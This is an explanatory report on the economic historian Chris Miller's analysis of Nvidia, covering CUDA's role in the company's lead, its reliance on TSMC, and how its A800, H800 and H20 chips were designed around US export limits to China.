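# Chris Miller on Nvidia, CUDA and the economics of AI chip design

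## Who Chris Miller is and how an AI chip reaches its buyer

Chris Miller is an American economic historian who studies the semiconductor industry, which makes computer chips, and its place in world politics. He is best known for *Chip War* (2022), a history of that industry. Since its publication, legislators and journalists have often asked him about Nvidia, the Californian company that designs most of the chips on which AI models run. Miller attributes Nvidia's lead to its software and its decision to have a company in Taiwan manufacture its chips. He is also a prominent participant in the debate over whether the United States should let Nvidia sell its chips to China.

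Miller is a professor at the Fletcher School, the graduate school of international affairs at Tufts University, and a nonresident senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chris Miller Bio* (2026), which dates from his April 2026 testimony to the commission, lists both posts. He has a doctorate in history from Yale, and his first three books were about Russia, covering the last years of the Soviet economy, economic policy under Putin, and Russian ambitions in East Asia. He is not an engineer, and his arguments about chips are mostly about companies, governments and money. He also works with the industry he writes about. The *Bio* on his website lists advisory work for semiconductor startups and for Greenmantle, a consultancy whose clients include asset managers.

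*Chip War* came out on 4 October 2022, three days before the US government announced sweeping limits on chip sales to China and eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The timing made Miller the obvious person to explain the new rules. Kirkus Reviews (2022) noted that he made no clear policy proposals in the book, but he later made some in testimony and newspaper articles. In a 2026 interview with the Brazilian business site NeoFeed, he said that the scale of investment in AI had surprised him and would be the most important thing to add to a new edition.

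### Computing power and the few who supply it

Miller's general thesis is that computing power drives AI and that its supply passes through a few companies and countries. He set it out in a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University on 26 February 2026. According to *Chips and Chokepoints* (Regan, 2026), he opened with a question he had put to ChatGPT about how AI works. The answer covered models, data and architecture but left out computing power, which Miller considers the main driver of AI's growth. He told the audience that the largest American technology companies "are struggling to acquire larger and larger volumes of computing power".

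AI models improve fairly predictably as they get bigger and learn from more data, a pattern researchers call the scaling laws. Both changes require more computing. A model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and every piece of training text has to pass through all or many of them. The number of calculations therefore grows with the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text, so doubling both increases it about fourfold. In *Chip War 2.0*, a lecture at the 2024 World Knowledge Forum, Miller concluded that better AI needs bigger systems, which need better chips, which in turn need better chipmaking machines. He called this a bet that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US government had all made.

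"Bet" is a fair word because much of Miller's evidence is what companies spend. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Miller (2025) conceded that software innovations could make computing power a less important input, but replied that the big firms in the United States and China were still investing heavily in it. Their spending shows what they believe, but they could all be wrong. They have kept investing since then, and Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2 billion for one quarter of 2026, up 106% on a year earlier.

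Miller's thesis is that AI cannot do without chips, but he does not claim that whoever has the most chips wins. In the same testimony he named three inputs to AI leadership: computing power, electrical power and "brain power", meaning skilled people. He said the United States had a large lead in computing and a shrinking one in talent, while China led in electricity. He doubted that AI was heading for a sudden leap to human-level general intelligence, and expected its effects to come from use across many industries over many years. He told NeoFeed that most of the economic value would come from applications built on the chips.

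The claim about supply is better supported, since one can count the suppliers. At Carnegie Mellon, Miller said that no country can make "not even an advanced chip, but a moderately advanced chip on its own". He showed each region's share of design software, silicon wafers, chipmaking machines and other steps. The United States has the largest share of the industry overall but still depends on Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China for critical steps. China has only a small share, despite its factories.

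Some of these links are chokepoints, meaning steps that almost nobody else can reproduce. The clearest case is the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which uses very short-wavelength light to print the finest patterns on a chip. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of them. In an interview with the economics writer Noah Smith, Noahpinion's *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*, Miller said the machine is so hard to copy because it has hundreds of thousands of components, and if each broke down once a year, the machine would basically never work. At that rate, a machine with 100,000 components would have a failure about every five minutes.

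At Carnegie Mellon, Miller used "supply elasticity" to judge when dependence on imports is a problem. It is of little concern if a product has several sources or if factories can quickly make more of it. Advanced chips do not have several sources, and factories cannot quickly make more of them.

### What the chip does

The main chip in this report is the GPU, or graphics processing unit. CPUs, the main processors in ordinary computers, are "infinitely flexible but run all their calculations one after the other", Miller writes in a passage of *Chip War* that appears in Goodreads' *Chip War Quotes*, whereas a GPU runs many copies of the same calculation at once. This slightly overstates the contrast, because modern CPUs also do some work in parallel, but GPUs do far more. Nvidia's GPUs have tens of thousands of small calculating units, or cores, according to *Business*, the opening part of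 the company's annual filing for fiscal 2026.

Engineers first wanted this for video games, where a computer must work out the colour of millions of pixels many times a second. AI turned out to need the same kind of arithmetic. A neural network, the type of program behind modern AI, works largely by multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of parameters. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns requires almost 17 million multiplications for each list, and none depends on the result of another. A processor that can do thousands at a time therefore finishes far sooner than one that does them one by one. In the early 2010s, Miller writes, Nvidia began to hear rumours that doctoral students at Stanford were using its GPUs for something other than graphics.

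AI companies use GPUs to train models and to run the finished models, which is called inference. During training, the model makes a prediction from some data, and a program measures the error and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce it. This process repeats through trillions of words. Inference produces answers without changing the parameters. Training a large model occupies thousands of GPUs for weeks or months. Inference consists of many smaller jobs, but it continues for as long as people use the model, and its cost rises with the number of users and the length of the answers.

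How well a chip does this work depends on its memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can read or write each second, as well as its calculating speed, because the processor can't use the model's parameters until they arrive from memory. A model with 50 billion parameters of two bytes each occupies 100 gigabytes. To produce one token (a word or a piece of one), the chip must read every parameter once and do roughly 100 billion operations. In round figures, an Nvidia data-centre chip of the mid-2020s might perform a thousand trillion operations a second and read four trillion bytes a second. At those speeds, the calculations take a ten-thousandth of a second and the reading takes a fortieth of a second, 250 times as long. The chip therefore cannot produce more than 40 tokens a second for a single user, and doubling its calculating speed would change almost nothing.

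Operators reduce the problem by serving many users at once, so that one reading of the parameters serves all of them. Each conversation still needs its own memory, and long conversations need a lot. Training does more calculation per reading, so it depends more on calculating speed. One chip can therefore be better than another for training but worse for inference, which is important for any rule that limits chips by calculating speed alone.

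High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, addresses the memory problem. Manufacturers stack memory chips, connect them with vertical wires, and place the stack right beside the processor. In the 2024 lecture, Miller described GPUs and their accompanying HBM as the currency of the AI era.

### From design file to data centre

Nvidia's engineers begin a new AI chip by describing what its circuits should do. Specialised software, most of it from American companies such as Synopsys and Cadence, helps them turn the description into a layout that fixes the place of every transistor (a tiny electrical switch) and wire. A leading GPU has many billions of transistors. The finished design, which takes several years, is a set of files. Nvidia is a fabless company, which means it designs chips and pays other companies to make them. Miller pointed out in 2024 that it has never manufactured a chip.

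The files go to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which manufactures chips that other companies have designed. TSMC starts with a wafer, a disc of extremely pure silicon that often comes from Japan. Lithography machines print the pattern of one layer onto the wafer, other machines etch material away or lay down films a few atoms thick, and the cycle repeats for dozens of layers over several months. Miller writes in *Chip War* that most of these tools come from five firms, three in California, one in the Netherlands and one in Japan. Without them, it is practically impossible to make advanced chips. The finished wafer holds dozens of identical GPU dies, the bare pieces of silicon that TSMC tests and cuts apart.

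Other factories make the memory. Only three companies produce HBM in large volumes: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Nvidia does not treat them as interchangeable sellers of a standard part, and in 2026 it announced a multiyear partnership with SK Hynix to develop the next generation.

Packaging, one of the harder steps, joins the processor and the memory. TSMC mounts the GPU and several stacks of HBM side by side on a thin base full of very fine wiring, so data travels only millimetres, and then attaches the whole assembly to a larger board. A shortage of packaging capacity can delay finished chips even when there are plenty of processors. Specialist firms, including the American company Amkor and the Taiwanese company SPIL, also do some of the packaging and testing. Nvidia's *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2025* lists both as partners in the company's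 plan to manufacture in the United States, along with TSMC and the electronics makers Foxconn and Wistron.

Foxconn, Wistron and similar firms, many of them Taiwanese, build the packaged chips into servers. In Nvidia's Blackwell generation, launched in 2024, a full liquid-cooled cabinet holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. These manufacturers often buy the chips from Nvidia and sell complete machines to the company that will use them, usually a cloud provider or an AI developer. Sales figures by country can therefore mislead. In its *Segment Information* for fiscal 2026, Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan ultimately came from end customers in the United States and Europe.

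The chips finally reach a data centre, where network equipment joins thousands of GPUs so that they can work on one model. Gregory Allen (2025), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote that a leading AI chip cost $25,000 to $60,000 and that the largest cluster in March 2025 had more than 200,000 chips. At those prices, 200,000 chips alone would cost $5 billion to $12 billion.

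Nvidia says in its 2026 filing that most of these steps still take place in Asia, though it is expanding into the United States and Latin America. Miller does not expect the geography to change much. He told NeoFeed that TSMC will have its most advanced factories only in Taiwan and the United States, and that most of that capacity will stay in Taiwan. A bad earthquake there, or a Chinese blockade, would stop the supply of AI chips to nearly everyone.

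Governments can also block chips from reaching buyers through export controls, which are rules that forbid some sales abroad or require a government licence for them. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, issues these rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In 2022 the bureau restricted China's access to advanced chips and to the means of making them, and extended US rules to certain chips from foreign factories (*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022).

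In Regan's account of the Carnegie Mellon lecture, Miller suggested that without such controls China might already have become a global leader in AI. This claim bears on one of the two main questions in his work on Nvidia, whether the United States should let the company sell its chips to China. The other is why Nvidia leads when its rivals can have their chips made in the same factories in Taiwan.

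## Why Nvidia leads: CUDA and manufacturing by TSMC

In *Chip War*, Miller attributes Nvidia's lead to two decisions. The company spent heavily on software that opened its GPUs to programmers outside graphics, and it never built a factory. He links the two decisions because running a factory would probably have left Nvidia without the money or attention to develop the software. Since most of Nvidia's rivals have no factories either, the software must account for most of its lead over them.

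### What CUDA does

Before CUDA, a scientist who wanted a GPU to do ordinary arithmetic had to encode the numbers as the colours of an image and the calculation as an instruction for shading pixels. The answer came out as another image. Few people outside graphics had the patience for this. CUDA, which Nvidia introduced in 2006, let scientists write their programs in a version of C, a common programming language. Kim (2026), in *Jensen Huang Resigns. Who Should Replace Him to Keep Nvidia Successful?*, credits Ian Buck, now a vice president at Nvidia, with inventing CUDA.

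Suppose a programmer wants to add two lists of a million numbers each. In CUDA, they write one short function, called a kernel, that adds a single pair of numbers, and have the GPU run a million copies of it. Each copy uses its own index number to find its pair. The hardware distributes the copies among its cores, but the programmer still has to decide how to group them and which data to keep in the small, fast memory beside the cores. For large AI calculations, these choices can make the program several times faster or slower.

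Most AI researchers today never write a kernel, because Nvidia's engineers have written libraries of them for common jobs, such as multiplying large tables of numbers or passing data between GPUs. Frameworks such as PyTorch, which Meta first developed, call these libraries in the background. A student can train a model in a few dozen lines of Python without seeing any CUDA code, even though the training depends on it.

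Nvidia gave CUDA away, but it officially supports the software only on its own chips. The company earned its money on the hardware, and charging for the software would have put off the students and scientists who might find new uses for it. CUDA also ran on ordinary gaming cards, so a laboratory could start with a few hundred dollars. Miller writes that it opened markets from chemistry to weather forecasting, and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, could only dimly foresee the biggest one, AI. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto trained an image-recognition network on two gaming cards in about a week and won the field's main contest by a wide margin. Fortune dates Nvidia's full commitment to AI hardware to around that year.

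*Chip War* puts the cost of this effort at $10 billion or more and attributes the figure to a company estimate from 2017. In its annual accounts for fiscal 2007 to 2017, Nvidia reported about $11.5 billion in total research and development spending, including the design of all its chips. CUDA software alone can't have taken nearly all of that, so the estimate must include much of the work on the GPUs themselves and is better read as the cost of turning a graphics company into a computing company.

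### Moving AI code to another chip

Users stay with CUDA because of the work they would have to do to leave. A company moving a language model from Nvidia's chips to those of AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in GPUs, may find the start easy. Most of its code is probably in PyTorch, which can send the same request to AMD's libraries instead of Nvidia's, so the model may run on the first day.

A company's AI software may also run slowly on chips from Nvidia's rivals, or stop at a kernel that the company's engineers wrote to speed up an important step. AMD offers a tool that translates CUDA kernels into its own very similar language, and much of the translation is just changing names. But Nvidia's GPUs run copies of a kernel in groups of 32, while AMD's data-centre GPUs use groups of 64, and their fast memories differ in size. A kernel tuned for one chip can therefore leave much of the other's capacity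 unused. The tool doesn't work for Google's AI chips, called TPUs, because TPUs work on large blocks of numbers and don't run separate copies of a kernel in this way. The team has to rewrite its custom kernels from scratch.

Next, the team has to check the answers, which is hard because the two chips will rarely agree exactly. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can affect the result. In a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting 100 million from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. Engineers have to work out whether a small difference is harmless rounding or a mistake, and in training a mistake may not show up for weeks.

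Once a team has a model working on one new chip, it must get the model working on thousands. It replaces the library that passes data between chips, adjusts how the model is divided among them, and learns how the new machines fail under load. It must also change its monitoring tools and its staff's habits. O'Byrne (2026), in *But China?*, points out that a generation of researchers learned on CUDA, which makes switching slow and expensive even when other chips exist. Their habits also help Nvidia in hiring and research, since new methods tend to appear first as code for its GPUs.

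### A chip company without a factory

Three engineers founded Nvidia in 1993. Miller writes that a new chip factory then cost over $100 million, more than even Silicon Valley's boldest investors would have risked on the founders, but that a couple of million dollars was enough to start designing chips. Even so, Nvidia ran out of cash in its early years, according to Fortune.

TSMC had made it practical for a company to design chips without manufacturing them. Before Morris Chang founded it in 1987 with money from Taiwan's government, nearly all chip companies manufactured the chips they designed. Chang offered to do only the manufacturing, for anyone. In an interview with the investment firm William Blair, Miller said this allowed many start-ups to hire a few designers without buying expensive equipment.

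Chip designers save money by sharing a factory. In Hear This Idea's *Chris Miller on the History of Semiconductors, TSMC, and the CHIPS Act*, Miller said that a new factory can cost $20 billion and that design needs the least capital of any part of the industry. Suppose the owner spreads $20 billion over five years, or $4 billion a year, and the factory can process 600,000 wafers a year. If the factory is full, each wafer's share of the cost is about $6,700. If a single designer owns it and needs only 60,000 wafers a year, each wafer's share is about $67,000. A foundry fills its factory with orders from many designers, so they all pay close to the lower figure.

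A second advantage, Miller says, is that a foundry learns from volume. Every wafer gives TSMC's engineers more information about what causes defects, and they apply it to the next customer's chips. The same logic applies across the industry. Miller told Arm's chief executive in Arm's *Tech Unheard Episode 3* that in the early days, companies such as Texas Instruments made their own wafers, chemicals and test equipment because nobody sold them. As the technology grew more complex, no company could be good at everything.

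Nvidia's results show how profitable this arrangement can be. In the quarter it reported on 17 November 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua, so it kept 56 cents of every dollar of revenue after costs and taxes. Huxiu's *后黄仁勋时代* (2026), an article on the company's prospects, gives Nvidia's share of TSMC's 2025 revenue as 19%. TSMC took in about $122 billion that year, so Nvidia paid it roughly $23 billion. That was about 11 cents of each dollar of Nvidia's revenue, which was $215.9 billion in its fiscal 2026, almost the same twelve months. TSMC had to spend about $41 billion on factories and equipment in 2025.

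Having no factory explains only part of Nvidia's margin. AMD gave up its factories in 2009 and has TSMC make its best chips, yet in 2025 it kept only about an eighth of its revenue as profit. The fabless model saves a designer the huge expense of building factories, but the price it can charge depends on how badly customers want its chip and how hard it would be to switch to another. Nvidia can charge more partly because CUDA makes switching hard.

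Nvidia's one manufacturing advantage over its rivals is that it has become TSMC's biggest buyer during a shortage. Huxiu reports that Nvidia uses about 60% of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, the packaging method that joins a processor to its high-bandwidth memory. Even rivals with excellent designs have to compete for the rest. *Deep Moats and Platform Shifts in Computing*, a newsletter essay, describes the advantage as self-reinforcing, because high margins give Nvidia the cash to secure priority at the foundry and to buy potential competitors.

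The drawback is that Nvidia depends on one supplier. According to a summary by TrendMacro, an investment research firm, of its conversation with the journalist Stephen Witt, TSMC makes virtually all of Nvidia's products and there is no back-up plan. Each foundry has its own rules for how engineers may draw transistors and wires, so moving an advanced chip to another foundry means redoing much of the physical design and testing it again, which can take a year or more. Nvidia has used another foundry before, when Samsung made a generation of its gaming chips in 2020, but it kept that generation's main data-centre chip at TSMC.

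Nvidia's dependence on TSMC also makes it dependent on Taiwan. Miller told William Blair that the island produces 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, while Saudi Arabia produces 10 to 15% of the world's oil. The 90% figure is a few years old, and TSMC has since begun to make Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona, which helps a little but could not replace Taiwan's output. Nvidia's main rivals also depend on Taiwan, so the risk does little to weaken Nvidia's position against them.

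### Does CUDA still protect Nvidia?

Huang argued in April 2026 that a competitor would have to copy far more than software. He was speaking in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Jensen Huang*, an interview where he was pressed on Google's TPUs. According to the summary in The Transcript Desk's *Jensen Huang*, he considers the real barrier to be programmability and the depth of the ecosystem. Programmability matters because AI methods keep changing. A chip designed for today's models may suit next year's badly, while a GPU needs only new kernels. The ecosystem grows because more users attract more libraries, which in turn attract more users. Huang also counts Nvidia's supply chain as an advantage, and said it could support a trillion dollars of business over the next several years.

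Arpu's *The Wrong Nvidia Moat*, a blog post, goes further and plays down CUDA. It argues that Nvidia sells a complete system of processors, network and racks that works now, to customers who are all in a hurry. A cloud company may be able to design a better chip for a particular job, but that takes years, and manufacturing and installing the chip takes more time. This explains well why a buyer with plenty of money might still choose Nvidia. It also implies that Nvidia's advantage will shrink when buyers are less rushed.

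Some of the largest buyers have already done those years of work. Google has used TPUs in its own data centres since 2015 and trains its Gemini models on them. Amazon designs a chip called Trainium, and in October 2025 it announced that a cluster of nearly half a million of them was running, mainly for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. That month, Anthropic also announced a deal for up to a million TPUs. These chips run some of the world's most demanding AI jobs without CUDA.

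A rough calculation shows why CUDA is less of a barrier to switching for a large customer than for a small one. Suppose that moving to another chip takes 50 engineers one year, at $500,000 each, or $25 million in all. Suppose also that an Nvidia chip costs $30,000 and the alternative is 20% cheaper for the same work, which saves $6,000 per chip. The customer would recover the cost of the move at about 4,200 chips. A university with 100 chips would save only $600,000 against that $25 million, while a cloud company with 100,000 chips would save $600 million. The cost of rewriting software is mostly fixed, but the saving grows with every chip. A few giant companies buy a large share of Nvidia's output, so its most important customers also have the strongest reason to switch.

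Huang disputes that they are leaving. Podcast Digest's *Jensen Huang*, another summary of the April interview, reports that he treats Anthropic as a one-off that explains all the talk of a shift to custom chips. He has a point about outside customers, because Anthropic accounts for much of the demand for rival chips that their makers do not use themselves. But his argument leaves out Google, which can keep its TPUs busy without outside customers and would have to buy a great many GPUs if it did not have them.

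In Marketplace's *Nvidia’s leadership shakeup could cost the company’s chip dominance* (2026), a radio interview from 18 November, Miller argued that Nvidia's market share could slip further because some of its big technology customers were already developing rival chips. The programme's host put that share at 70 to 90% and said it had been slipping for about a year. Nvidia's sales doubled over the same year, which can happen while a company loses share if the market grows faster.

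Miller said on Hear This Idea that dominant chip companies lose their position mainly when they fail to anticipate big shifts in technology. His example was Intel, which suffered when data centres moved from the CPUs it specialised in to GPUs and other designs. Nvidia gained from that shift, but a move from general GPUs to custom chips could hurt it in the same way. Unlike Intel, though, Nvidia almost certainly anticipates the shift that threatens it.

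AI coding agents, programs that write and test software with little human help, are a newer threat because they could lower the $25 million cost of moving in the calculation above. Huxiu reports that Anthropic told prospective investors that its Claude Mythos model had moved one inference task to AMD's GPUs in about three days. Such a job used to take dozens of engineers six to twelve months. If agents cut the cost of a move to a tenth, the break-even point falls from about 4,200 chips to about 420, and hundreds of mid-sized companies might find it worthwhile to leave Nvidia.

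Defenders of CUDA reply that someone must still verify and optimise the generated code. Huxiu itself cautions that the AMD test covered a single task, not the migration of a whole system. The code's speed matters as much as its correctness. If a rival chip is 20% cheaper but the new code runs at only 70% of its proper speed, the customer needs 43% more chips and pays 14% more than before.

The reply correctly identifies the remaining work, but it is a weaker reason to think that people must do it. An agent can check its results against the old CUDA program's output, time the new code, and try again thousands of times. Rounding differences and failures that appear only on thousands of chips are harder to test automatically. Agents will therefore probably reduce the protection Nvidia gets from kernels and libraries sooner than the protection it gets from years of running large clusters reliably,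 and they can't change its hold on packaging capacity.

Coding agents of this kind did not exist when Miller wrote *Chip War*, and his recent writing on Nvidia's future has been about politics in Washington. The Financial Times published his "What Will Nvidia's Post-Huang Era Look Like?" between Huang's resignation on 12 November 2026 and his return eleven days later. According to a Chinese summary of the article, Newtalk's *「晶片戰爭」作者：輝達挑戰華府對中鷹派 調查不會止於黃仁勳* (2026), Miller argued that Huang's aggressive lobbying had made enemies for Nvidia in both parties and that the company's influence over technology policy would shrink considerably. He expected investigations to reach other executives, and he thought the $25 million Nvidia had given towards President Trump's White House ballroom would become a liability once Democrats took control of Congress in January. Miller found it ironic that China,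 the cause of most of the quarrel, accounted for only a small part of Nvidia's revenue.

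## The A800, H800 and H20: chips designed to fit under US limits

China used to be a much bigger customer, providing about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in the year to October 2023, even though the US government had restricted exports of the company's best AI chips in October 2022. Nvidia kept the business by selling China modified chips that fell just under the limits. When the government changed the rules to stop those sales, Nvidia designed another chip to comply with them.

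### The 2022 rule, the A800 and the H800

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), an AI chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both a computing speed limit and a connection speed limit. The bureau scored a chip's computing speed by multiplying its trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on, and set the limit at 4,800. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores exactly 4,800. The limit on connection speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other processors, was 600 gigabytes a second. The bureau would normally refuse a licence for any chip that reached both limits.

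Connection speed matters in training because the GPUs working on one model must keep exchanging their results. The A100, Nvidia's leading chip since 2020, scored 4,992 for computing and had a connection speed of exactly 600, so it needed a licence. Its much faster successor, the H100, also needed one.

Nvidia could meet the US limits by lowering either computing speed or connection speed, and it chose connection speed. The A800 was an A100 with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, and the H800 was an H100 with its connections slowed to the same rate. Both kept the full AI computing speed of the originals.

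This surprised the officials who wrote the rule. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report by Gregory Allen, they had assumed that Nvidia would need several years to design such a chip, and that Chinese customers would have to use the V100, which dated from 2017, in the meantime. They did not know that Nvidia builds tiny electrical fuses into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts. The company blew some of these fuses on finished A100s to slow their connections, and was offering the A800 by November 2022. The H800 needed only a minor redesign.

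The slower connections made little difference to Chinese buyers. Suppose each step of a training run takes one second of calculation, after which the chip exchanges 90 gigabytes with its neighbours. The exchange takes 0.1 seconds on an H100 and 0.225 seconds on an H800, so the whole step takes about 11% longer on the H800. Engineers can hide much of that delay by sending data while the chip is still calculating. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim wrote that the H800 matched the H100's performance. That slightly overstates its performance on jobs that move a lot of data, but buyers seem to have agreed. Allen cites reporting by The Information that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling while the A800 and H800 were legal.

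### What the gap in the rule allowed

Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not change the rule until October 2023. Allen testified to Congress that Nvidia's disclosed sales to China over roughly that year were more than $9 billion. The figure includes chips that few people use for AI, so sales of the A800 and H800 alone were lower. The H800 was on the market for nearly seven months of that time, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*.

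The best-known use of these chips was to train V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024 and that came close to the best American models of a few months earlier. DeepSeek said it used 2,048 H800s. The training took 2,788,000 GPU-hours, or about 57 days on that many chips. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.6 million, not counting the many experiments before the final run. Buying 2,048 chips at $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million. That is less than 1% of Nvidia's sales to China in the year before the ban, so the gap in the rule let through far more computing power than V3 needed.

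DeepSeek probably did train V3 on H800s, as it said, even if it also owned H100s. As the analyst Ben Thompson pointed out, many of DeepSeek's technical improvements compensate for slow connections between chips, which would have been an odd priority for a team with plenty of H100s. Some analysts doubted the company's account because it could not legally have bought H100s and had good reason to hide any it owned. CSIS cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and its parent company had at least 10,000 H100s.

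Miller (2025), in *US Chip Export Controls and China's AI*, proposed judging the controls by three things: China's ability to make chips, the sophistication of its AI models, and its share of the market for AI infrastructure. DeepSeek's V3 model is evidence of sophistication. It is weaker evidence about whether limits on chips can work, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that the first limits did not cover.

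### The 2023 rule and the H20

The government said it changed the rule because chips below the 2022 limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the connection test. It kept the limit of 4,800 on computing speed, now called total processing performance, and both the A800 and the H800 were above it.

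It also added a limit on performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this limit, Nvidia could have split a chip like the H100, which scores about 15,800 on total processing performance, into four smaller chips that scored about 3,950 each, and a buyer could have used four in place of one. Splitting a chip does not change its density, so the density limit still applies to the smaller chips. The law firm Baker McKenzie described the change as a response to workarounds of this kind.

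For data-centre chips, the rule had two tiers. A chip was in the upper tier, where the bureau would normally refuse a licence for China, if it had either of the following:

- a total processing performance of 4,800 or more
- a total processing performance of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more

Companies could sell chips in the lower tier if they notified the bureau first and it did not object. This tier covered chips with either of the following:

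- a total processing performance from 2,400 to just under 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92
- a total processing performance of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92

About three weeks after the government announced the rule, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) published details of the H20, a chip in neither tier, in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*. The table compares it with the earlier chips. The H20's figures come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion operations a second for the H100, but that figure assumes a shortcut for tables of numbers that contain many zeros. The rule uses the speed without the shortcut, which is half as high.

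| Chip | Computing speed (trillion 16-bit operations a second) | Total processing performance | Connection speed (gigabytes a second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |

The H20's computing speed shows how closely Nvidia worked to the limits. The chip does 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 148 by 16 gives a score of 2,368. It does 296 trillion on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score. That is 32 points, or 1.3%, below the 2,400 at which the lower tier begins for a low-density chip.

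The H20's performance figure of 2,368 is still above 1,600, so its density also had to stay below 3.2. It uses the same piece of silicon as the H100, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024). EvoKernel's *NVIDIA H200 SXM 141GB*, a specification page for another chip of that generation, gives the area as 814 square millimetres. That makes the H20's density 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, compared with 19.4 for the H100. At the same performance, a chip smaller than 740 square millimetres would have exceeded the 3.2 limit. The rule pushed Nvidia into using a very large piece of silicon and leaving most of its computing capacity idle.

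Neither version of the rule limited memory bandwidth. Nvidia gave the H20 six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, one more than the H100 has. It also restored the connection speed to 900 gigabytes a second, because the bureau no longer restricted it.

### Weak for training, strong for inference

Training depends mainly on calculating speed, and the H100 and H800 calculate 6.7 times as fast as the H20. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on the same number of H20s, and calculating speed had been the only constraint, training would have taken more than a year instead of 57 days. Lin and Heim argue that a quicker correction of the 2022 rule would have put the company in this position.

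The H20 is much slower than the H100 at processing a prompt but slightly faster at generating the answer. A model with 30 billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 60 gigabytes. If the prompt is 10,000 tokens long, the chip first processes all of it together, which requires about 600 trillion operations. At full speed, this takes an H100 0.6 seconds and an H20 4 seconds. The chip then generates the answer, reading all 60 gigabytes for each token. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, this takes an H100 18 seconds and an H20 15 seconds, so both chips take about 19 seconds in total.

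Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, changed this balance because they write out many intermediate steps before they answer. If the model in the example writes 10,000 tokens, the H20, which the government had allowed as the weaker chip, takes about 154 seconds, while the H100 takes about 180.

Published figures also show the H20 ahead of the H100 at running language models. Patel and his co-authors put the lead at more than 20%. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Performance Analysis of NVIDIA H20 and L20 AI Inference Chips*, a technology blog post, reports about 10% in a test with a 13-billion-parameter model and 16 requests at a time. The lead disappears when a chip serves many more users at once, because calculating speed then becomes the limit again. In the example above, an H100 would produce more text in total once about 44 people were using the model. Long conversations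 raise that number because the chip has to read more data from memory.

Miller discussed what this means for policy in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, an August 2025 podcast with Heim and the host, Jordan Schneider. He said the controls should focus on computing speed if the goal is to stop China from training high-end models, and more on memory bandwidth if the goal is to constrain inference. He called this "one of the key axes of debate" but did not choose between the goals. Heim replied that it is hard to draw such a precise line. AI companies now train new models on large amounts of text generated by their existing ones, so a chip that is good at inference also helps with training.

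Somala, in *Ban the H20*, also criticised the controls for concentrating on training hardware. Leicht, in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, objected that banning inference chips would expand the policy's purpose from keeping China away from the frontier of AI to holding back ordinary economic uses as well. Heim's point makes a limit on computing speed alone difficult to defend, even for someone who cares only about training. But Leicht is right about the side effect, because a limit on memory bandwidth applies equally to a laboratory training its next model and a company running a customer-service chatbot.

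### The ban and return of the H20 in 2025

On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence for the H20 and chips of similar performance. Such letters take effect without a published rule. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* notes that the United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 125% the same day. Heim said on the podcast that, according to press reports, the new limit was a memory bandwidth of 1.4 terabytes a second, about a third of the H20's. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use. It was also reportedly preparing another chip for China, the B30 or B40, which Heim expected to have cheaper and slower memory.

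Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July. Four days later, Nvidia announced that it would apply to resume H20 sales and that the government had assured it of licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, suggested that the licences were a concession in return for Chinese rare-earth magnets, but Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had told the Senate after talks in June that there would be no such exchange.

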